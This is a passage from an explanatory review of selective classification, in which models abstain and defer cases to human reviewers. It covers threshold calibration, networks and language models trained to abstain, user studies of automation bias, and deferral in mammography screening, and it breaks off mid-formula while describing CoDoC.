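A coverage target is simpler because it concerns only the scores. To decide 70% of cases, the builder sets the threshold at the 30th percentile of the scores on held-out data. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, call this coverage calibration. It doesn't need correct labels, so the builder can use recent unlabelled cases. With 2,000 of them, the coverage in use should typically be within one or two percentage points of the target if the mix of cases stays the same.

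*A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) proposes SCROSS, a method for builders who don't want to hold any data back from training. It works with any two-class model that outputs probabilities. SCROSS uses cross-fitting, which divides the training data into K parts, usually five, and trains K models, each on all the parts but one. Each model then scores the part it was not trained on, and every case gets a score this way.

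SCROSS then finds the required percentile of the pooled scores, θ̂. It also splits the scores at random into two halves and finds the same percentile in each, θ₁ and θ₂. The final threshold is a weighted average:

θ = 0.707 θ̂ + 0.293 (θ₁ + θ₂)/2

The weights, 1/√2 and 1 − 1/√2, come from a theorem on how to combine such estimates with the least variance. Finally, the builder trains the classifier on all the data.

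Pugnana and Ruggieri compared SCROSS with the plain percentile method and with two methods that train a network to abstain. They used eight datasets, mostly on credit and income, and six coverage targets from 75% to 99%, which made 48 comparisons. SCROSS came closest to the target in 19 and had the best accuracy on accepted cases in 27, counting ties. The percentile method came closest in 11 and was the most accurate in 16. On the tabular datasets, though, SCROSS and the percentile method usually differed by less than one percentage point in both coverage and accuracy.

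Some misses were large. On one set of loans, only 2% of which ended in default, SCROSS's coverage was 62% against a target of 75%. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that the imbalance between classes made the percentile hard to estimate. Changes over time may also have contributed, because in the three datasets with the largest misses, the test cases all came from a later period than the training cases. On the two datasets they split at random, SCROSS was within one percentage point of every target.

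SCROSS is of little use for a finished model, because cross-fitting requires the original training data and K further rounds of training, even if the optional last training step is skipped. A vendor's customer has neither the data nor the means to retrain, but can take the percentile from its own recent cases instead.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold on English text for a 95% accuracy target, it met the target in only 8 of 51 other language and country settings. Even Learn then Test missed its target in some of their tests on newly collected data. A certificate also covers only one combination of model, score and threshold, so a vendor's model update can invalidate it even if nobody at the hospital changes a setting.

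The 5% chance of failure applies once, when the builder draws the calibration data, not separately each day. If the draw is unlucky, the true error rate stays above the target until someone sets the threshold again.

The error rate among accepted cases is also an average, and the rate can differ between kinds of case. For example, the 700 accepted cases could include 650 routine scans with 7 errors (about 1%) and 50 scans from an unusual machine with 7 errors (14%). Testing each kind of scan separately would reveal the difference, but each test needs its own sample of the sizes given above. Error rates can also differ between social groups, and checking them requires a separate sample of the same size for each group. However large the sample, the average is not the probability of an error for one patient, whose scan may be much easier or harder than most.

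The guarantee also does not cover the 300 cases that the system defers. If a hospital's radiologists err on those cases as often as the model would have, its overall error rate will be no lower than if the model had answered every case, even when the guarantee holds for the automatic answers.

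## Would retraining the model to abstain work better?

An abstain option added after training can only use what the classifier has already learned. Models that learn to abstain during training often make fewer errors at the same coverage. However, most of the improvement seems to come from more accurate classification rather than better choices about when to abstain, and an organisation can get much of it by training a classifier in the ordinary way and then setting a threshold for abstaining.

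### Three ways to train a network to abstain

Researchers are still developing methods that train the model to abstain, which *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) calls "ad-hoc" methods. Three of them have been the usual baselines.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, put three outputs, or heads, on top of a network's shared layers. The prediction head returns class probabilities as usual. The selection head returns a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and the system answers if it is at least 0.5. An auxiliary head learns the same task as the prediction head, but plays no part once training ends. The builder chooses a target coverage c, and training minimises

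½ [ Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, c − φ)² ] + ½ L_aux

Here ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on training case i, φ is the average of g over the training cases, λ is set to 32, and L_aux is the auxiliary head's average loss on all cases. Suppose four cases have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2. If the network keeps them all, the average loss is 0.6. If it sets g to 0 for the last one, the average loss falls to 0.13 and coverage falls to 75%. With a coverage target of 75% there is no penalty, so abstaining lowers the total loss. With a target of 90% the penalty is 32 × 0.15², or 0.72, which is more than the 0.47 saved by abstaining. The auxiliary head trains on every case because the network would otherwise focus on a subset before it had learned useful features, and overfit to the wrong cases.

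Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add one class to the output and treat each case as a horse race. The network divides a stake of 1 between bets on the m real classes and a reserve. If the correct class is y, it gets back o times its bet on y, plus the reserve. Training minimises

−ln(o · p_y + p_reserve)

The payoff o has to lie between 1 and m. Below 1 the best strategy is never to bet, and above m it is to bet everything. Take o = 2.6, which Liu and colleagues used for photographs of house numbers. If one of ten classes has a 90% chance of being right and the others share the rest equally, the best strategy is to bet 0.84 on that class and hold back 0.16. If the chance is 50%, the best strategy is to bet 0.19 and hold back 0.81. Below about 38%, it is to bet nothing. The system abstains when the amount held back exceeds a threshold, which the builder can change without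 retraining the model.

The ideal reserve is therefore a fixed function of the class probabilities. Liu and colleagues also say this, and they regard the better internal features the network learns as the core of their method, rather than the rejection score.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also add a class for abstention, but use the network's record on each training case to decide how hard to push towards it. Each case has a target t, which starts at 1. After each pass through the data, it moves towards p_y, the probability that the network currently gives to the labelled class:

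t ← αt + (1 − α)p_y

The loss for the case is

−[t ln p_y + (1 − t) ln p_abstain]

When the network learns a case easily, t stays near 1 and the loss is almost the ordinary one. If α is 0.9 and the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of only 20%, t falls to about 0.48 after ten passes, so slightly more than half of the training weight for that case is on abstaining.

### The argument for training the two together

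Geifman and El-Yaniv argue for training a network to abstain by comparing it to studying for an exam. The exam has one question on each of ten topics, and students answer any five. Alice studies the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten, so Alice should get the better mark. A network that will answer only 70% of cases could likewise devote its capacity to those. When they plotted the internal features of a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, the rejected images of aeroplanes, ships and birds were badly mixed up, whereas an ordinary network kept its classes fairly well apart even among the images it rejected.

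The exam argument depends on study time being short, but a large network may be able to learn all ten topics well. A model that neglects the rejected cases may also be useless on them if no reviewer is available.

*Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, gives a more formal reason. The system learns a function h that predicts the class and a function r that decides whether to reject. Under Chow's rule, a confidence threshold is the best possible r if h is based on the true class probabilities. But when h comes from a limited family of models, the cases the system should reject may be far from the boundary between the classes.

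An example adapted from theirs shows how badly a threshold can then perform. Suppose 1,000 patients have blood-test readings spread evenly from 0 to 10. The model predicts "ill" above 5 and "healthy" below, and is more confident the further a reading is from 5. It is right about everyone with a reading above 2, but half of the 200 patients below 2 are ill, so it makes 100 errors.

| Rule | Patients deferred | Errors among the rest | Error rate |
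|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Defer the least confident (readings from 2 to 8) | 600 | 100 | 25% |
| Defer readings below 2 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

The confidence threshold hands 600 patients to doctors without removing a single error, because the model is most confident exactly where it fails.

This is a good argument for a second function but a weak one for retraining, because a builder could freeze the model and fit the rule "defer below 2" to held-out cases, as the learned rejectors described earlier do. Retraining adds something only if the classifier gets better when it no longer has to fit the odd region. Cortes and colleagues note that a predictor may become more accurate if it doesn't have to fit systematic outliers. In the blood-test example, the ill patients at the bottom of the scale might pull a fitted cut-off below 5, and some healthy patients would then get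 the wrong answer. Cortes and colleagues also report a notable improvement over the best existing confidence-based algorithm in experiments with kernel methods, an older family of classifiers. Deep networks can draw far more complicated boundaries than a single cut-off, so they should gain less from retraining.

### Where the gains on images came from

Huang and colleagues compared the three methods with a softmax threshold on an ordinary network. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

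| Coverage | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

At 80% coverage, the ordinary network gets 84 of 8,000 images wrong and Deep Gamblers gets 53 wrong. That is a worthwhile difference. But two of the trained networks were already more accurate at full coverage, before they had abstained on anything. (Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet only for coverages up to 95%, so its figure for 100% is the ordinary network's.)

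Counting errors at 90% coverage separates the two effects. The test set has 10,000 images, so each system withholds 1,000:

| System | Errors on all images | Errors among the 1,000 withheld | Errors among the 9,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax threshold | 679 | 419 | 260 |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 415 | 197 |
| Self-adaptive training | 605 | 431 | 174 |

Self-adaptive training leaves 86 fewer errors than the softmax threshold: it makes 74 fewer and catches only 12 more by abstaining. Deep Gamblers catches four fewer than the threshold, so its whole advantage comes from higher accuracy. These counts slightly understate how well the trained methods catch errors, since errors are harder to find when there are fewer of them. However, Huang and colleagues copied the rival methods' results from earlier papers, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from unrelated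 details of training.

Feng and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023). They trained networks with these methods, discarded the selectors and ranked the answers by the classifier's own scores. This beat the learned selectors by a significant margin, at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation. They concluded that the methods had done well because they produced classifiers that generalised better, which fits what Liu and colleagues had said about their own rejection score. Adding an entropy term to the training loss improved the results further, so Feng and colleagues were objecting to the separate selector rather than to retraining.

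Another comparison didn't show even the overall gain. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) tuned the competing methods on validation data and measured what share of CIFAR-10 images each could keep, rather than abstain on, at a 2% error target. The softmax threshold kept 75.1%, Deep Gamblers 74.2% and SelectiveNet 73.0%. The paper's own trained method kept 80.6%, which suggests that training can still help. That result calls for some caution, though, because these methods all ranked at or near the top in the papers that introduced them.

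### Language models that learn to decline

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of accounting to language models. Their comparison had the advantage that every method started from the same model and used the same training data. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The strongest competing method trained to abstain was TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

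The first comparison was between TruthRL and the untrained starting model with a confidence threshold, set so that both answered the same share of questions. The starting model would have got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong, almost the same as the 84.6% reported earlier for a threshold on semantic entropy. Training had therefore not improved the choice of which questions to leave unanswered. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because it gave better answers. The number of wrong answers it corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, was 5.1% of the questions answered.

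If better answers explain the difference, training for accuracy alone should do about as well. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and left abstention to a threshold. Their best confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. They included two more abstention-trained methods. R-Tuning teaches a model to add whether it is sure, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its treatment of abstentions as training proceeds. The table gives average error rates, with equal coverage within each row:

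| Abstention training | Error rate of that method | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no extra training. The comparison with TruthRL was closer. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Averaged over all 27, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower.

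The study tested small models on short factual questions, and results may differ for larger models or other tasks. It shows that a team with the means to retrain can train for accuracy and add the abstain option afterwards. It doesn't show that adding a wrapper to an old model is enough, because the accuracy-trained models were also retrained. After retraining, the team has to refit the confidence score. Accuracy training often made Llama's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe fitted to the new model still separated them well.

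### The price of retraining

To retrain a model, a developer needs its weights, the original training data or a good substitute, and enough computing power. A hospital that buys its classifier from a vendor usually has none of these. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate SelectiveNet for each of six coverage targets on CIFAR-10, using 300 passes through the data for each. Deep Gamblers needs only one run for all coverages, but Liu and colleagues note that a single run on ImageNet could take weeks. Zhang and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors for their reinforcement learning, half of them to run the model that judged the answers. The probe they added afterwards is a logistic regression, which takes little computing power to fit once the training questions have been answered and marked.

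A model trained for a target coverage also needs held-out cases to set its threshold. A SelectiveNet model trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of the test images before Geifman and El-Yaniv reset its threshold on separate data.

Validating a retrained model may cost more than the computing needed to retrain it. A retrained classifier gives different answers, including on cases that the old one got right. If retraining reduces a model's errors from 80 to 70 in 1,000 cases, it might have corrected 30 answers and spoiled 20, and no earlier test could have found those 20 new errors. The organisation has to repeat its tests, and a regulator that approved the old version may want to examine the new one. With a wrapper, every automatic answer is one that the tested model would have given. The abstain rule and the reviewers still need testing, but the evidence about the classifier remains valid.

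A trained policy is also harder to change. If reviews become more expensive, the owner of a wrapper can lower the threshold the same day. SelectiveNet can also be adjusted after training, to some extent. When Geifman and El-Yaniv moved the threshold of the version trained for 70% coverage to cover 90%, its error rate was 2.65%, compared with 2.43% for the version trained for 90% and 2.89% for the softmax threshold. When they moved the version trained for 90% to 70% coverage, its error rate was 0.51%, which was worse than softmax at 0.42%.

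TruthRL offers much less control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues retrained it with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In a separate test on one model, coverage was nearly complete when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9. As the reward increased further, coverage changed little and sometimes rose instead of falling. Adding a threshold to such a model can only reduce the number of questions it answers, because a threshold can't recover answers to questions the model has already declined.

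### When to retrain

For a purchased or already approved model, a wrapper is usually the only practical choice, and the evidence gives little reason to think retraining would work much better. If the model's confident errors follow a pattern, as in the blood-test example, a rejector fitted to the frozen model is the next thing to try.

Retraining makes sense when the classifier is too inaccurate, since no abstain rule can correct its answers. The developer should train the new model for accuracy, then fit a score and threshold to it. The developer can also try a model trained jointly to classify and abstain, but should compare its selector with ranking the same network's answers by softmax probability, at the coverage the organisation intends to use. If the softmax ranking does as well, the selector is unnecessary.

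Joint training is most likely to work better when the model has to be small, for example to run on a cheap device, and the share of cases sent to people will stay fixed for years. A small model can't learn everything, so it may help to let it ignore the cases it will never decide.

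## How do people decide the cases a model hands them?

Whether a wrapper or a retrained model selects the cases, the benefit depends on how people decide them. Most estimates of that benefit come from simulations. Researchers collect answers from people working without AI and use those answers for the cases the model would have deferred. For example, Raghu and colleagues calculated error rates for diabetic retinopathy using grades that doctors gave independently of the network.

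Such a calculation assumes that people decide deferred cases as they would if no AI were involved. This may not be true, because the reviewer may know that the model abstained, may see the answer it would have given, and works through a queue with few easy cases.

Seeing the machine's answer matters because people tend to follow it even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to label short phrases as descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, with scripted suggestions from a fictitious program. On ten ambiguous phrases, participants were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. The gain from correct suggestions could be due to chance, but the drop from wrong ones was large. About half of the participants who received suggestions on these phrases said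 the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

Participants rated the program as equally competent and trustworthy whether or not it abstained, so abstaining doesn't necessarily reduce users' trust in a system. But every participant used the program, so the experiment can't show whether people decide a deferred case the same way they would without AI.

### Telling people that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set off the cameras, so about seven in ten images contain no animal, and a model can save people work by discarding the empty ones. Their model deferred an image to a person when its score for "animal" fell between two cut-offs. Based on simulations with old human labels, they chose cut-offs that deferred about 1% of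 images.

They then showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 online participants, who had to judge whether an animal was present. Each person saw 20 images with each of four kinds of message. The researchers picked the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them. These were the participants' accuracy rates:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
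| "Model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people took.

Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Participants who saw a wrong prediction were right only 41.9% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random.

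Bondi and colleagues explain this asymmetry by how often people would have agreed with the model anyway. With no message, 69.6% of answers matched the model's on images it got right, so showing its prediction could correct at most the other 30.4%. On images it got wrong, only 44.9% of answers matched, so showing its prediction could make up to 55.1% of answers wrong. In both cases, accuracy changed by about a sixth of the maximum possible. Participants were therefore no more likely to be swayed by wrong predictions than by right ones, but wrong predictions had a larger effect because there were more answers they could change. Showing the prediction also raised agreement more when people had low confidence in their own answers (11.6 points) than when they had high confidence (4.5 points).

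The participants found these images hard even with the most helpful message. Individual volunteers had labelled the wider collection with about 96% accuracy, so error rates on ordinary images would have been a poor guide to error rates on deferred ones. People and the model also tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images the rule deferred. If people performed at the same rates on that mix, they would get about 60% right, so handing over the images would improve accuracy very little.

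In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes. An AI system passed two groups the images on which it expected people to do better than the classifier, which alone would have got 60% of them right. Telling people that the images came from an AI made little difference to their accuracy. The group that knew got 84.5% right, and the group that didn't got 83.7%. A third group, given randomly chosen images, got 67.1%. People who received the images chosen by the system also felt more capable and more satisfied with the task, whether or not they knew about the AI.

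The choice of cases mattered far more here than the message did. Hemmer and colleagues' system chose images that suited people, while Bondi and colleagues' rule, like a plain confidence threshold, chose images that were hard for the model. According to Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), the system should also make this choice rather than the reviewers. People and an AI together beat the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI, because people judged their own abilities poorly.

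### Withholding one diagnosis among several

A doctor often has to answer several questions about one patient, and a model may be confident about some and not others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026). The patients were in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease often cause it, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment. The model scored each cause separately, so it could withhold one score and show the other two.

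Each clinician decided nine written cases based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see some scores replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The second group first had to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion either way. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding.

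No working system could use their withholding rule, because it relied on the correct diagnoses, which at least four physicians had determined for each patient. The rule withheld 28 of 135 predictions, and the model was right on only about 10% of those 28. This let the researchers study how clinicians react to a deferral without a poor confidence score affecting the results. A real threshold also withholds many correct answers, as in the 1,000-case example.

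The main results cover only decisions about those 28 predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

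Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. When the predictions were withheld, unneeded treatments returned to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had at that baseline. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

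The intervals are wide because the results come from few predictions and patients differ greatly. The difference could be real even though the intervals overlap, since the statistical model accounts for repeated decisions by the same clinicians on the same patients. Compared with no AI, the fall in accuracy to 50% and the rise in missed treatments to 42% were statistically significant. The fall to 55% was not, so it's unclear whether withholding predictions fully restored accuracy. The researchers compared each group only with the cases without AI, so they didn't test whether the five-point recovery was significant.

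The result for missed treatments also needs some caution. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and their primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld, an almost complete recovery. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with withholding, but that change was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could have contributed to the differences.

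Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why clinicians might miss more treatments when the model defers. Clinicians may take a missing score as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition, even though they confirmed beforehand that it doesn't mean this. The visible scores may also bring some conditions to mind more easily than others. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the tool shows a high score for heart failure but defers on pneumonia. Heart failure already explains the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may not look for a second cause.

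The extra missed treatments were concentrated among the 181 clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Their rate of missed treatment rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the tool withheld its predictions, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had used AI. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw the predictions and recovered 13 when the tool withheld them, while physicians lost 10 and recovered two. These comparisons were exploratory, and the study was too small to test them. The clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with AI may not be why they did better.

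A written case leaves out much of ordinary practice. The clinicians spent about 20 minutes on nine cases online and had no real patient to examine. At a bedside they might feel more pressure to be right, and with more training they might better understand what a deferral means.

### Why the two experiments differ

Bondi and colleagues found that announcing a deferral helped, while Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatments after a deferral message. Their different baselines explain part of this difference. Bondi and colleagues' baseline of 58.4% comes from people who had already practised with the AI and were seeing its predictions on other images, so it reflects an AI-assisted task with no message about a particular image. Jabbour and colleagues' baseline comes from clinicians who hadn't yet seen the tool, which is closer to what simulations assume.

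The number of questions per case probably matters too. Each image had one question, so a participant whose model deferred had no other prediction about that image, whereas a clinician could see two scores alongside a missing one. Bondi and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which can rise even if people miss more animals, as long as false alarms fall by more. The participants also differed, with one group coming from an online panel and the other treating such patients professionally. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other datasets or for experts.

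### What the reviewer should see

For a single yes-or-no question, it is reasonable to tell the reviewer that the model has deferred but hide its prediction, at least until the reviewer has answered. Whether showing the prediction helps depends on how often it is right on deferred cases. At the rates Bondi and colleagues measured, it would have to be right more than 63% of the time to do more good than harm. At Papenmeier and colleagues' rates, the threshold is about 79%. The model in the 1,000-case example is right on 78% of deferred cases, between the two thresholds, so a builder would have to test with the actual reviewers whether showing the prediction helps.

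The form of the prediction may also matter. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had participants classify statements as true or false with help from the language model GPT-4o. Their system decided the statements on which the AI was confident and delegated the rest to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of the delegated statements made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. That assessment was a probability, so participants could see that the AI was unsure, whereas Bondi and colleagues' participants saw a statement that an animal was or wasn't present, with no probability attached.

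Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a language model before or after forming their own opinion. The doctors scored 85% and 82% respectively on diagnostic problems, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The model alone scored higher than any of these, so following it was usually wise. Following a model is less likely to be wise on deferred cases, which the system selects because the model is unsure. Very good advice can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters were more likely to reduce their effort when the algorithm's advice was of very high quality.

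When a case involves several questions, Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the screen should make the unanswered ones hard to overlook. A hospital could require a separate yes or no for each condition on which the model deferred, or hide all the scores until the clinician has judged those conditions. Their experiment didn't test either design. Hiding all the scores permanently would also remove the correct predictions, which helped clinicians. Where the model was mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the group with selective withholding.

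Information about the case may help people more than the model's prediction does. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when they had contextual information unavailable to the AI, but not, on average, when they had the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A wrapper that sends the radiologist only the scan could therefore lose one of the main advantages of asking a person.

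A system can also learn which cases to show with extra information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of information for a case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here r₀(x) is the expected human error without the information, such as the model's prediction, and r₁(x) is the expected error with it. The best policy shows the information only where r₀(x) − r₁(x) is positive, starting with the largest differences if there is a limit on how often the system can show it. Suppose reviewers err on 30% of blurred scans without the prediction and 36% with it, but on 20% of sharp scans without it and 12% with it. The system should then hide the prediction for blurred scans and show it for sharp ones.

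Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case for the first time both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore give each training case to at least two people, one with the information and one without, and train a model of human error for each condition. Errors in these estimates can make the learned policy for when to show the information worse than never showing it, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. In two user studies, the policy did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see the information. Its advantage varied by task, possibly because people follow advice less when they haven't asked for it.

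### When every case is hard

Deferred cases take longer to review than the average case. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a difficult image takes five to ten seconds and an easy one about a second. If the same ratio held in the 1,000-case example, letting the classifier decide 700 cases would save between a fifth and a third of the reviewers' time, instead of 70%. The work may also feel harder. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated the difficulty of cases with withheld predictions at 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI.

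Deferral also changes how common each class is among the cases people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained classifiers to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of training images showed the condition. Three deferral methods that handed over 10% of all images deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with collapsed lungs. If 3% of a hospital's patients have a condition, and the system defers 10% of all patients, including half of those with the condition, then 15% of the patients in the reviewers' queue have it.

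Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of cases affects people's decisions. They asked 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The images came from those that a deferral method had handed over, after the researchers removed unclear ones. The galaxies were smooth in half of the images for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. The researchers didn't tell participants the mix or whether their answers were right.

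People were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their images. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when these made up 90% of the images, 72% when they made up half and 79% when they made up 10%. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell as they became more common. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the two unbalanced groups, largely because most images in the unbalanced groups belonged to the class that people got wrong more often.

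This is the opposite of the well-known prevalence effect, in which people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier work that found the effect among newly trained airport screeners and in breast screening. They think their own participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do when the answer to five multiple-choice questions in a row is "B". In the two unbalanced groups, participants who switched answers after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. This did not happen in the balanced group. The analysis was exploratory, and the participants had no professional experience of how common each class is.

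For experts, the effect could go either way. A radiologist who is used to finding a disease in 3% of scans may hesitate to diagnose it in 15% of a deferred queue. But the higher share might also keep the radiologist more alert, as the prevalence effect implies. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, and a hospital could go further and give them recent figures for its own queue. Their study did not test either remedy.

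Pesenti and colleagues found no change in accuracy over the 150 images, but they had chosen that number to avoid tiring people, so their result is weak evidence about a full working day. The other deferral experiments described here were also short, so they can't show how months of difficult cases affect reviewers' accuracy or willingness to stay in the job.

They can't measure loss of skill either. A radiologist who reads only the deferred scans sees fewer clearly normal ones and may gradually lose a sense of how much healthy patients vary, and a trainee may never acquire it. If either happens, the human error rate that justified the threshold will no longer be accurate, and the hospital will find it harder to return to the old procedure if the model fails. Direct evidence would require following the same reviewers for months before and after a system arrives, and testing them on the same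 mix of easy and hard cases each time.

Until a hospital has such evidence, it can mix some ordinary scans into the deferred queue. In the 1,000-case example, adding 50 of the 700 confident cases would give reviewers one easier case for every six hard ones. This would keep them in practice and make the queue more like the work they trained for, but they would have 50 more cases to review.

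## What has deferral achieved in medical screening?

Breast-cancer screening has produced the largest tests of deferral with real patients. These studies suggest that selective automation could cut the number of readings radiologists do by more than half. Several also found more cancers, but mainly because AI helped radiologists read scans. Only some of the evidence covers systems in which nobody reads the scans on which the model is confident.

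### How screening programmes read mammograms

European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries find this hard to sustain because they lack experienced breast radiologists. In Germany, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. In the UK, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may arbitrate.

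Nearly all the scans that radiologists read are of healthy women. In PRAIM, a large German study described below, the programme recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 women, recommended a biopsy for 10.4 and found cancer in 6.2. Two radiologists read each scan, so finding about six cancers takes 2,000 readings. A model that could safely clear half of the scans would save 1,000 readings.

Because cancer is rare, researchers report the detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women) and the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) rather than relying on the overall error rate. They also use sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

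### CoDoC

Google researchers designed CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, for medical models that a hospital can't modify. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe the method, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2023. CoDoC doesn't use the images. A builder sets it up as follows:

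1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true outcome from a biopsy or other follow-up.
2. Fix the model's own cut-off, the score at which it starts to report disease.
3. Sort the cases into four groups by true outcome and clinician's opinion, and estimate how common each score is in each group. Smooth the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't have too much influence.
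4. At each score, calculate the advantage of asking the clinician.
5. Defer at the scores where the advantage is positive, and use the model's answer elsewhere.

Below the cut-off, where the model would report no disease, the advantage at score z is

λ · f(z, flagged | disease) − (1 − λ) · f(z, flagged | healthy)

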